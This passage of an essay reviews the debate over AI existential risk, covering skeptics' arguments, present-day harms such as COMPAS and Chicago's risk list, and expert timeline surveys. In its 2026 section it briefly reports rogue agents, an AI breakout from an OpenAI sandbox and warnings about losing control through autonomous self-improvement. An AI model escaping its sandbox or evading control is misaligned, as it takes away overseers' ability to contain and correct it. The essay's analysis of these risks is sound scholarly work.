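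Nobody has shown that designing AI is such a problem, though, and people who design AI face the same limits. They manage with shortcuts and approximations, and machines can too. Perfect chess was far beyond any computer in 1997, but Deep Blue still beat Garry Kasparov. Complexity theory can show that the computation required rises steeply, but not where human ability lies on that curve. The argument therefore casts doubt on unlimited self-improvement but does little to rule out machines that could outplan their supervisors.

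Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in a 2016 answer to the website Edge's annual question that every breakthrough in AI had been years in the making, and that there was no scientific reason to expect a sudden and sustained series of them. Enthusiasts had predicted such a series in the 1950s, the 1960s and the 1980s. Brooks thought people were misled because they inferred a machine's broader competence from its performance on one task, an inference that works well with other people. Someone who can translate a story about a child's death can also tell you who in it will mourn, but a translation program probably can't. He expected progress to be "slow and steady, and not explosive, and not existentially dangerous".

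The last of those claims does not follow from the others. Slow progress can also surpass human ability, though it gives people more time to notice and fix problems. Uneven progress is even less reassuring, because a system might become superhuman at breaking into computers long before it can fold laundry. Software whose performance exceeds its understanding tends to fail when its surroundings change.

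### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng used his Mars comparison at least three times. He gave the fullest version in a 2015 interview, Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*. He said that hundreds of years from now people might be dying of pollution in overcrowded Martian colonies, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said evil AI might likewise appear in hundreds or thousands of years, but he didn't know how to do anything useful about it. In a written answer in *Andrew Ng Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, he added that "we haven't even landed on the planet yet". At a San Francisco conference in March 2016, he said he had no objection to committees on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it" (Fortune, 2016).

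Ng's claim was about what research could achieve at the time, and he did not say the danger was impossible. Etzioni was more dismissive, telling GeekWire the same year that an asteroid was much more likely to wipe out life than AI was to "turn evil".

Dafoe and Russell replied with a story from physics. On 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford, perhaps the world's most eminent nuclear physicist, called the prospect of getting energy from atoms "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong, but not how often, and even Szilard's idea took 12 years to become a bomb. The World Economic Forum article has a more useful reply, from two writers who expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. Like Bostrom, they still wanted to start early on safety work, which is slow.

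Neither reply answers Ng's complaint that researchers had nothing to work on. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" answered it three months after his conference talk by describing specific research problems. Ng could still have objected that experiments with vases and mops would teach researchers nothing about superintelligence.

### The cost of alarm

In December 2015 ITIF announced ten nominees for the year's worst anti-technology idea and invited the public to vote. "Alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse" won the Luddite Award with 27% of the vote. The other nominees included advocates of a ban on killer robots, states that restricted automatic licence-plate readers, and the paper industry, which had opposed electronic labels.

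Atkinson, ITIF's president, gave an economic reason for the award. He thought doomsday talk "spooks policymakers and the public" and was likely to erode support for AI research and adoption, which would deprive the country of productivity, jobs and higher wages. He did not think Musk or Hawking were Luddites themselves, and he found it ironic that hardly anyone was spending as much as Musk on AI research, including safety research.

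The vote is very weak evidence, since ITIF chose the nominees and anyone could take part. Atkinson's argument is more serious, although he predicted a loss of support and did not show that one had happened. It also depends on the other skeptical arguments, because if AI does pose a threat of catastrophe, the harm from any delay that alarm causes has to be weighed against that threat. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that nuclear engineers who study meltdowns are not forgetting the benefits of cheap electricity.

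Sven Koenig, who wrote to the White House for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, was more even-handed. He thought superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive, and he complained that the press quoted celebrities who were not experts. But he thought exaggerated optimism was harmful too. People who overrate AI use it carelessly where it doesn't work, and their disappointment can turn into a backlash against research.

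Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, told the White House that doomsday scenarios "belong in science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". He thought officials should avoid alarming language when nobody could quantify the risk. But a risk that nobody can quantify may still be large, and Hagemann himself wrote that it was "not clear" whether a runaway AI was possible. He was content to leave such concerns to private efforts such as OpenAI, which was then a non-profit but set up a profit-making arm three years later.

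### No imminent threat

The most authoritative reassurance of 2016 came from Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study, which plans a report on AI every five years. A panel of 17, including Etzioni, wrote the 2016 report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016). The panel's main finding on doomsday, quoted in Horvitz's slides *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), was that there was "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The panel added that nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", or was likely to in the near future.

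Russell accepted the sentence about an imminent threat. But in *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*, an *MIT Technology Review* article, he objected that by dismissing people with long-term concerns, the panel had implied "that there is no long-term risk". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, thought the panel had been too hasty about unforeseen technological shifts. Etzioni was satisfied and said that "the fearmongering is not based on any data".

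The panel's instructions support Russell. Horvitz's slides show that the panel had to consider the next 15 years in a typical North American city. It could reasonably find no imminent threat within those limits, but it had no basis for a conclusion about 2050. The wider study did include the longer term, and its founders had listed "loss of control of AI systems" among 18 subjects for attention.

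AAAI's submission to the White House shows that someone could doubt the doomsday scenarios and still support safety research. Stephen Smith wrote that the successes of AlphaGo and IBM's Watson had given people a false impression of general intelligence, and that research should not suffer because of "potential dystopian futures". He still called safety research urgent because autonomous systems make decisions faster, and on a larger scale, than people can monitor. He cited the arms race in high-speed trading and suggested that the government consider limiting speed and scale in some settings.

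### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor set out the most developed skeptical position of recent years in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that it will transform the economy over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is trivial.

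Their forecast depends on separating three processes. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, and diffusion is the spread of those products as people and organisations adapt to them. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, give a code editor with built-in AI as an example of innovation, and individuals using one to create simple apps as an example of early adoption. The speed of each process is limited separately, so a large advance in invention doesn't produce equally large effects. A hospital, for example, can't reorganise itself as quickly as a model can improve.

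Narayanan and Kapoor also call the usual picture of superintelligence "incoherent". They expect that controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs. They recommend resilience against catastrophic risks, and argue that drastic measures to stop superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Their forecast is meant as the median outcome, and they attach no probabilities to it. A median forecast can be right even if there is a 1% chance of disaster, so the essay is a weak answer to someone worried about that chance.

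*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, disputes that gradual effects would show AI to be like earlier technologies, since something quite unlike electricity might also spread slowly. Slow diffusion also offers little protection against an accident inside the company that builds a system. An AI model can't change how a factory works until the factory buys it, but it could break out of a test before anyone has bought it.

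Narayanan (2026) has since addressed the theory's limits in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul in July. He said that the theory holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He took that possibility seriously but was "not particularly losing sleep over it".

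Narayanan explained why in a note in September, after Anthropic published a chart showing how much of its research its own models were doing. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Narayanan argued that delegating tasks to AI, automating whole processes, making faster progress and setting off an intelligence explosion are different things. He cited programming as a precedent. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that users are much better off. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, leaving people the work in between that is hard to formalise.

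Narayanan calls this human bottleneck "a good thing" because it keeps people in control. But it also slows companies down, so those in a race have a reason to remove it. He thinks control could break down at a fully closed loop of self-improvement, and considers that loop a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power. I. J. Good's 1965 scenario begins with the same loop. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates claims about the direction of AI from claims about its speed and scale. Narayanan and the people who fear an explosion now disagree mostly about speed and scale.

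### The skeptics in 2026

Ng has hardly changed his mind. In September he called extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science" and accused the industry of stoking them for publicity and to shape regulation. He made a similar charge in 2023, when he said large companies wanted rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. The latest warnings began after an Anthropic researcher resigned in public, and Constantin reports that The Next Web, a technology news site, found imitation but no coordination among those who followed. A company's motive for repeating a warning doesn't make the warning false, and Russell and Dafoe were university professors when they gave theirs.

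LeCun is not worried about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He blames recent incidents with rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where developers run untrusted software, according to *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026). In October, he told reporters in Seoul that AI evolves gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system could suddenly appear and rule humanity, according to Park's Korean report for iNews24 (2026). He said that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets. LeCun now chairs AMI Labs, a company developing a different kind of AI, so he has a commercial reason to think today's language models are a dead end.

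Etzioni has moved further. In a debate, he and Tegmark disagreed about whether a rogue AI or human error caused a breakout from an OpenAI sandbox that summer. But Etzioni (2026) reports in *Etzioni on AI* that they agreed that companies can't regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

The breakout could involve both rogue AI and human error. An engineer's carelessness explains why the sandbox had a hole, but not why the system went through it. If the breakout did harm, it would count as an accident in the 2016 paper's sense. LeCun's explanation is reassuring only if developers can be relied on to seal their sandboxes against increasingly capable systems.

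Some of the old premises no longer hold. In a 2014 essay, Etzioni pointed out that AI programs "cannot even read elementary school textbooks". AAAI's description of all AI as narrow was fair in 2016, but one model can now write software, prove theorems and plan a holiday. Even LeCun exempts mathematics and software from his complaint that AI only reproduces what people already know. The forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarises some warning signs Etzioni listed in 2020 that would suggest general AI was approaching. They included limited versions of the Turing test, which AI has passed, and fully self-driving cars, which carry passengers in several cities but still can't go everywhere a human driver can.

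The Stanford panel's remark about machines with long-term goals is only partly out of date. Agents now pursue a goal through hundreds of steps without help, but normally a person sets the goal and the agent stops when the task is done. Brooks has also been right about physical work. Researchers at the White House workshops suggested that a robot as good as a person at all routine housework would be a sign of general AI, and nobody has built one. LeCun thinks robots will need an entirely new kind of AI before they can handle actions they haven't trained for.

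The skeptics' doubts about runaway self-improvement have held up best. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that the AI companies hide this by assuming their models will work it out. Claude does a growing share of Anthropic's research, which makes that assumption less far-fetched than it was in 2016, but AI still doesn't improve itself without people. OpenAI wrote in September that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that developers should not attempt it until they can do so safely, because people could lose "practical control over AI development".

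## The case for putting present harms first

Crawford and Calo helped organise the 2016 White House workshops, where dozens of speakers described what AI could do for medicine, energy and everyday life. That October they wrote in *Nature* that the talks had also exposed a "major blind spot". Hospitals, courts, lenders and employers were already using AI, but there was no agreed way to measure its effects on people over time. They thought fears about the future were distracting researchers from these systems, and quoted Domingos's remark that the real trouble with computers is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world".

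Crawford and Calo also blamed researchers who dismissed fears of superintelligence. Many who thought the field was far too young to produce it were content to see barely tested software used in courtrooms. Crawford and Calo gave no evidence that worry about the future had drawn anyone away from studying such software. Researchers have since tested that claim in experiments.

### Three responses and a proposed fourth

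Crawford and Calo called the most common response to AI's social effects "deploy and comply". A company releases a product, follows the law and industry practice, and fixes whatever causes a scandal. Google adjusted its photo software after it labelled Black people as gorillas, and Facebook made an exception to its ban on images of naked children after removing a famous photograph of a girl fleeing napalm in Vietnam. This approach is weak because nothing changes until somebody has been harmed and others have noticed. They also counted Google's proposed "red button" for runaway AI as an example of this approach, whereas Bostrom saw the same line of research as a safeguard against catastrophe.

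Another response is to build values into the design. Developers work out whom a product will affect and use focus groups to learn what those people care about. Crawford and Calo wanted more of this, but pointed out that developers using such methods usually assume the system will be built. The methods give little help in deciding whether the system should exist, or whether a prototype is too unreliable to use in a hospital.

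Thought experiments had dominated public debate. Besides superintelligence, people discussed the trolley problem, in which someone must choose whether to divert a runaway trolley from five workers towards one. Commentators used it to ask whom a self-driving car should kill. Crawford and Calo thought this left out more useful questions, such as how safe a self-driving car should be before it goes on the road and whether the money spent on such cars would do more good in public transport.

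They proposed a "social-systems analysis" of a system's possible effects on everyone, at every stage from conception to regulation. It would draw on law, sociology, anthropology and other disciplines, and begin with how differences in wealth and access to services shape the data that AI learns from. It would also cover who can demand an explanation for a decision. People on low incomes often never learned why a lender had refused them, although wealthy investors had a right to understand decisions about their money.

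Crawford and Calo's social-systems analysis is more an agenda than a method. An analysis of all possible effects on all parties has no obvious end, and they didn't say what finding would show that a system was acceptable. Amodei and colleagues at least described experiments that could fail. The case for a social-systems analysis therefore rests mostly on its examples.

### The asthma patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a large project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. The most accurate programs were neural networks, whose reasoning people couldn't read. A less accurate program, whose rules people could read, learned a rule that a history of asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying.

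According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors thought that asthma patients with pneumonia probably did die less often than other pneumonia patients. Those with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and they probably sought help sooner because they paid more attention to their breathing.

About 11% of the 14,199 patients in one of the project's datasets died. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of asthma patients die in intensive care but 20% would die at home. A program trained on the records would rank asthma patients among the safest, because their death rate is 5% compared with 11% overall. If the hospital then sent 100 of them home, 20 would die instead of 5. The program has estimated P(death | asthma, usual care), but the hospital needs P(death | asthma, sent home). More records of the same kind would only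 make the wrong estimate more precise. The hospital causes this distributional shift by acting on the prediction, because sending patients home removes the treatment that kept their death rate low.

Crawford and Calo wrote that the program told doctors to send these patients home, but the researchers caught the error before any clinical trial. The researchers knew how to repair the neural networks, for example by leaving asthma out of the data, but rejected them because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received extra care, a network might have classified them as safe to send home too.

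The project chose logistic regression, a simpler statistical method that had made the same mistake, because the researchers could see the number attached to asthma and change it. It was less accurate than a neural network, which on one dataset rated a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression. Caruana and colleagues later built a readable model that was slightly more accurate than the alternatives they tried on the dataset of 14,199 patients. It learned the asthma rule again, along with rules that chest pain and chronic lung disease lowered the risk, probably for similar reasons.

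The example supports Crawford and Calo's view that researchers have to study the hospital as well as the software, because the error came from the hospital's admission habits and it took doctors to explain it. But the doctors could explain the rule only because it appeared in readable form in one of the programs, so readable models contributed as much to the explanation as broad social inquiry did.

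### Risk scores in court

COMPAS is commercial software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) at the news organisation ProPublica compared the county's scores with records of who faced a new charge within two years. The predictions were right about equally often for black and white defendants, at 63% and 59%, but the mistakes differed. Among people who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who reoffended, 48% of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28% of black defendants.

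Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the software was unbiased because it sorted both races with about the same accuracy. ProPublica answered that things look very different to the defendants it wrongly classifies as future criminals. Both descriptions can be true at once. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) and *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) explain why. If two groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect, a score can't be equally reliable for both groups and also produce the same rates of false alarms and misses. Invented numbers show how this happens:

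| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People later arrested again | 500 | 300 |
| People rated high risk | 500 | 300 |
| High-risk people later arrested again | 300 (60%) | 180 (60%) |
| High-risk people not arrested again | 200 | 120 |
| False alarms among all who stayed out of trouble | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

In both groups, a high score means a 60% chance of another arrest, and the software misses 40% of future arrests. But people in group A who aren't arrested again are more than twice as likely to get a high score as those in the other group. A court could equalise the rate of false alarms by using a different cut-off for each group, but then a high score would no longer mean the same thing in both. Even with better engineering, someone has to choose between these kinds of fairness.

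Later work has found problems with ProPublica's figures, but the gap remains. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in the data that raised the apparent reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but had little effect on the rates of false alarms and misses. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, point out that the records show who gets arrested, and that nobody has reliable data on who commits crimes. They find that models like COMPAS worsen the racial bias in their data. They also argue that this bias can be corrected without losing useful accuracy, because the usual measure of accuracy counts predicting biased arrests as success. Their point about arrests also applies to ProPublica's error rates, which come from the same kind of records.

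*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) found no racial disparity in reoffending within COMPAS's risk groups over short periods. It suggests that unequal housing, employment and social support may affect who reoffends over longer periods, but a better risk score would not provide any of these.

### Chicago's list

Chicago's system was a list of people, not "heat maps" as Crawford and Calo described it. In March 2013 the police listed 426 people they considered at high risk of involvement in gun violence. The software counted each person's links to murder victims. A person was linked to a victim if police had once arrested the two together, or had arrested each of them with the same third person.

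*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Both groups were victims of shootings at about the same rate, and the list had no detectable effect on the city's murder rate. Only 3 of the next year's 405 murder victims were on the list. People on it were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though this estimate is based on nine people from the list and five from the matched group. Chicago police said that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that this may have helped to catch the right people, so the extra arrests are weaker evidence of harm than Crawford and Calo implied.

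District commanders received names but almost no guidance on what to do with them. Fortune (2016) reported that Hollywood blamed such failures of implementation more than the idea of predictive policing. The police said they were already using a newer version of the software. But the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that nobody from the department or its outside evaluator had assessed versions 2 to 5.

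By July 2018 the police had scored 399,412 people. They gave a score to anyone with even a single arrest for a non-violent offence, but not to gunshot victims who had never been arrested. Arrests counted even if a court later acquitted the person, and the police didn't update the scores for almost two and a half years. One commander guessed that 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's own data identified 16.3% as gang members. The police ended the programme in November 2019, after receiving $3.8 million in federal grants to develop it.

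### Who is harmed and who decides

People can object to Chicago's list without having any opinion about superintelligence. Someone could accept Bostrom's argument and still want the list abolished, or think superintelligence is impossible and support the list's use. Many skeptics in 2016 wanted people to adopt AI faster, whereas Crawford and Calo's argument gives reasons to restrict some uses of it.

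The view also differs from concrete safety research. Amodei and colleagues blame accidents on poor design, so the natural remedy is better design. This account fits the asthma error well but the Chicago programme less well, because even a perfect prediction of who would be shot would have left commanders without a way to help. Crawford and Calo wanted people to be able to decide against a system before anyone builds it, whereas the five problems Amodei and colleagues described in 2016 arise after somebody has decided to go ahead. Crawford and Calo also asked whether the police were using similar techniques to find officers likely to commit misconduct. Researchers testing the software's accuracy would not raise that question, because it concerns who has the power to watch whom.

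Both ProPublica and Saunders et al. could measure harm from existing systems by comparing predictions with what happened afterwards. Nobody can do that for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and waiting for such evidence is the reactive approach that Bostrom thought unworkable for extinction risks.

### From the pause letter to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the environmental costs, biased training text and misleading fluency of large language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote that paper, published a hostile reply within days. They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic media,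 but thought its talk of powerful digital minds drew attention away from the companies responsible for exploited workers, data taken without permission, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose how they build their systems and hold them accountable for the results.

Geoffrey Hinton, who had recently left Google to speak about extinction, said in an interview that year that Gebru's concerns were not "existentially serious" (recounted in Kasirzadeh, 2024, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*). Each camp was now telling the public that the other had its priorities wrong.

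Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna extended the criticism in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, which treats predictions of doom and of utopia as two forms of the same hype. That argument has become less convincing as models have learned to write software and prove theorems. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai make a better case because it doesn't depend on AI being weak. The people who design a risk score choose what counts as accurate, and opponents of fairness rules can then present any departure from that choice as harmful to the public. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report equivalent results for mortgage lending. This problem becomes more important as AI becomes more capable, since institutions will have reason to hand more decisions over to it.

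### Attempts to join the two concerns

In a 2018 paper, Seth Baum tried to reconcile the two camps, which he called "presentists" and "futurists". He thought a more important division was between researchers who pursue AI out of intellectual interest and those who want it to benefit society. In his view, both camps would gain if more researchers cared about social effects, and if technical work and policy aimed to make all AI more beneficial. He expected that emphasising near-term AI would often help, because more researchers and officials were interested in it. This is sensible advice for building a coalition, but a presentist might reasonably suspect that futurists were using present harms to recruit for another cause.

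Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued in 2019 that the divide was a mistake because the two sets of concerns are connected. How a country deals with today's systems affects what it can do about later ones. A country that learns to audit court software, for instance, will have inspectors and legal powers it may need for stronger AI. Both camps therefore have a reason to support the same institutions, though they may still disagree about what the inspectors should examine first.

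Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone proposed in 2020 that researchers replace the labels "near-term" and "long-term" with four questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects will appear, how certain they are, and how extreme. Chicago's list and Bostrom's paperclip maximiser differ on all four. But neither old label clearly fits the possibility that existing AI slowly weakens democratic government, with effects that are distant, uncertain and severe.

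Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause a catastrophe. In the usual "decisive" hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster. In the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together can do irreversible damage.

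One imagined version is set in 2040. Fake media have destroyed trust, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Criminals have taken control of household devices and use them to attack power grids. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer believe any news source, and governments are too busy with problems at home to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

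Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. The main example is COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. It shows that a shock can travel quickly, but most of the affected economies recovered, so it is poor evidence for a collapse without recovery. The imagined trigger, simultaneous attacks on three continents' power grids, would be a disaster even in a healthy society, so the scenario doesn't show how much the earlier harms contribute. To the objection that nobody could track so many interacting causes, Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic, and recommends simulations and a search for early warning signs. Until that work is done, the hypothesis describes a possible route to catastrophe whose likelihood is unknown.

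The two hypotheses call for different kinds of governance. For sudden disasters, Kasirzadeh recommends central control and international monitoring, as with nuclear weapons. For accumulating harms, separate regulators would watch their own sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Some research would help with both kinds of risk. Kasirzadeh points to the readable models that researchers developed to address social harms and to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside large neural networks.

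Even when research on present harms and research on extinction share methods, funders must decide how to divide a budget between them. Kasirzadeh wants research on how social harms compound to receive as much attention as research on failures of superintelligence, which would leave less money for superintelligence research unless the budget grows. Anyone who counts Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives will fund work on present harms only where it also reduces the risk of extinction. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not all social harms have existential implications. But a defendant who stays in jail because of a wrong score has a claim to a remedy whether or not the error contributes to an existential catastrophe.

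The remedies can also conflict. Central control might restrict the most powerful AI to a few closely supervised companies. This would make it easier to stop a dangerous project, but it would also strengthen those companies, and the 2023 reply to the pause letter listed the concentration of power among the harms AI was already causing.

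## Whether it matters how far off the danger is

In 2016, defendants with wrong risk scores were already in jail, but nobody knew when, or whether, AI would become capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Much of that year's argument was about the date, and people often confused the question of when very capable AI would arrive with the question of whether a distant date was a good reason to put off preparing. The second question depends mostly on how long the preparations take. Someone can expect superintelligence in 2090 and still want to start work today, or expect it in 2030 and think it will be harmless.

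### Etzioni's survey

In March 2016 the AAAI sent a one-question survey to 193 of its fellows on Etzioni's behalf. The fellows are researchers whom the society honours for important contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, from a group that studies AI forecasts, Etzioni gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we" would achieve it. He had 80 answers, a response rate of 41%:

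- In the next 10 years: nobody
- In 10 to 25 years: 7.5% (6 people)
- In more than 25 years: 67.5% (54 people)
- Never: 25% (20 people)

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a subtitle claiming that few of the people who should know "believe AI is a threat to humanity". He complained that Bostrom's main evidence on dates came from surveys of researchers, and offered his own survey as a refutation. He regarded 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he could count 92.5% of respondents as seeing no foreseeable danger.

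Dafoe and Russell replied that Etzioni's survey hadn't asked whether superintelligence was a threat. Russell himself had answered that it was "more than 25 years" away, and Etzioni's article used that answer as evidence that experts were unworried. Bostrom would probably have given the same answer, since he had written that surveys of experts put too little probability on late dates. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

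Their main point was that a risk can matter even if it is far off. By Etzioni's logic, they wrote, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. The comparison suits the remedy, since rebuilding an energy system takes decades. It suits the cause less well, because every year of emissions adds to the warming, while another year of work on speech recognisers in 2016 didn't add to the danger from superintelligence in the same way. Their comparison with nuclear meltdowns answers a separate complaint, that people who worry about AI forget its benefits. Rutherford's "moonshine" remark is a warning about experts who say something will never happen, as a quarter of Etzioni's respondents did about superintelligence.

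Their evidence was weaker when they cited Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey that did ask about harm. They wrote that more than half of the most-cited AI researchers who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. But only 29 had replied, so "more than half" may mean 15 people. Dafoe was also a research associate at Bostrom's own institute, the Future of Humanity Institute. The institute reported that a fuller comparison of the two surveys had found similar results.

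Etzioni answered on the same page. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said Bostrom had already accepted an apology by email. He was glad that all three of them opposed personal attacks, wanted to judge the risk on data, and thought the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that "time will tell" on the rest. He did not respond to the objection that his data had nothing to do with threats.

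The multiple-choice format also hid how likely the fellows thought an early arrival was, which someone deciding whether to prepare needs to know. Etzioni learned only their best guesses. A fellow who saw a 30% chance of superintelligence within 25 years and a 70% chance of it later would tick "more than 25 years", and so would one who was certain it was a century away. All 54 people who ticked that answer could have held the first view.

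### Surveys that asked about probability and harm

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked 549 people in four groups for the probability that a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person by various dates. They had 170 replies (31%). The median respondent gave an even chance by 2040, and the median among the 29 highly cited researchers was 2050. Those researchers also gave only a 50% chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years. People with these views would mostly have picked "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's 2016 survey, so its results don't refute Bostrom's.

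Respondents put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 18% on average, but the average was 8% among the highly cited researchers and 24% among participants in conferences on general AI. About two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom helped to organise, so the 18% is a poor guide to what the whole field believed.

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed a broader sample. In May and June 2016 they contacted all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 (21%) replied. Dafoe was a coauthor, and the Future of Life Institute helped fund the survey. However, the invitation didn't mention the subject, so people with strong opinions about AI risk were less likely to be overrepresented among those who replied.

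Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a harder test than Müller and Bostrom's. The combined answers gave a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. But when they asked some respondents about every occupation instead of every task, the answers gave a 50% chance only within 122 years. These results are inconsistent, because machines that can do every task can do every job.

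The fuller results in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) show that other changes of wording also had large effects. People asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50% gave a median answer of 40 years away, but others asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median of 30%. Those who first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, put the chance of full automation within 20 years at 0.01%, while those asked directly about tasks put it at 10%. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected such machines in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected them in 74. The blog Slate Star Codex concluded that it was hard to argue that AI experts had a strong opinion on the date.

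The respondents' views on the danger were easier to interpret. Grace and colleagues showed them Russell's argument about objectives that leave out things people care about, and 70% said it pointed to at least a moderately important problem (31% moderately important, 34% important and 5% among the most important in the field). The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of such machines would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example.

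Yet 63% thought working on Russell's problem now was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and only about 8% thought it was more valuable. Most of these researchers evidently accepted that the danger was real but thought it could wait. Etzioni's question couldn't have revealed that they held both views. A survey also can't show whether they were right to think it could wait, because that depends on what happens between the first clear warning and the arrival of the machines.

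### When waiting is safe

Waiting for a warning before starting safety research is safe only if, once people recognise the warning, there is still enough time to do the research and get developers to use it before dangerous AI arrives.

The arrival date doesn't appear in this condition. Suppose the research takes 20 years:

| Years until dangerous AI | Years of warning | If research starts now | If research waits for the warning |
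|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 5 years late | 10 years late |
| 50 | 10 | 30 years early | 10 years late |
| 100 | 10 | 80 years early | 10 years late |
| 50 | 25 | 30 years early | 5 years early |

If the warning comes ten years ahead, people who wait for it are ten years late whether the danger is 15 years away or 100. The two writers had this in mind when they said in the World Economic Forum article that a good outcome would probably take "several decades of research and coordination effort". But nobody has measured *r*, the time the research takes, and their estimate was a guess by people who wanted more of the research.

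Waiting can make sense if the danger is distant and its date is known. If dangerous AI were certain to arrive in 2066 and the research took 20 years, it would be sensible to start in 2046. In 2016 nobody had that certainty. Among respondents to the AI Impacts survey who were asked for probabilities, the median estimate was a 10% chance of machines outdoing people at every task within 20 years, and a 30% chance within 40. On those figures, a 20-year programme had a 10% chance of finishing too late if it started in 2016, and a 30% chance if it started in 2036. When the survey asked for dates instead, the answers implied a 50% chance that the later start would be too late.

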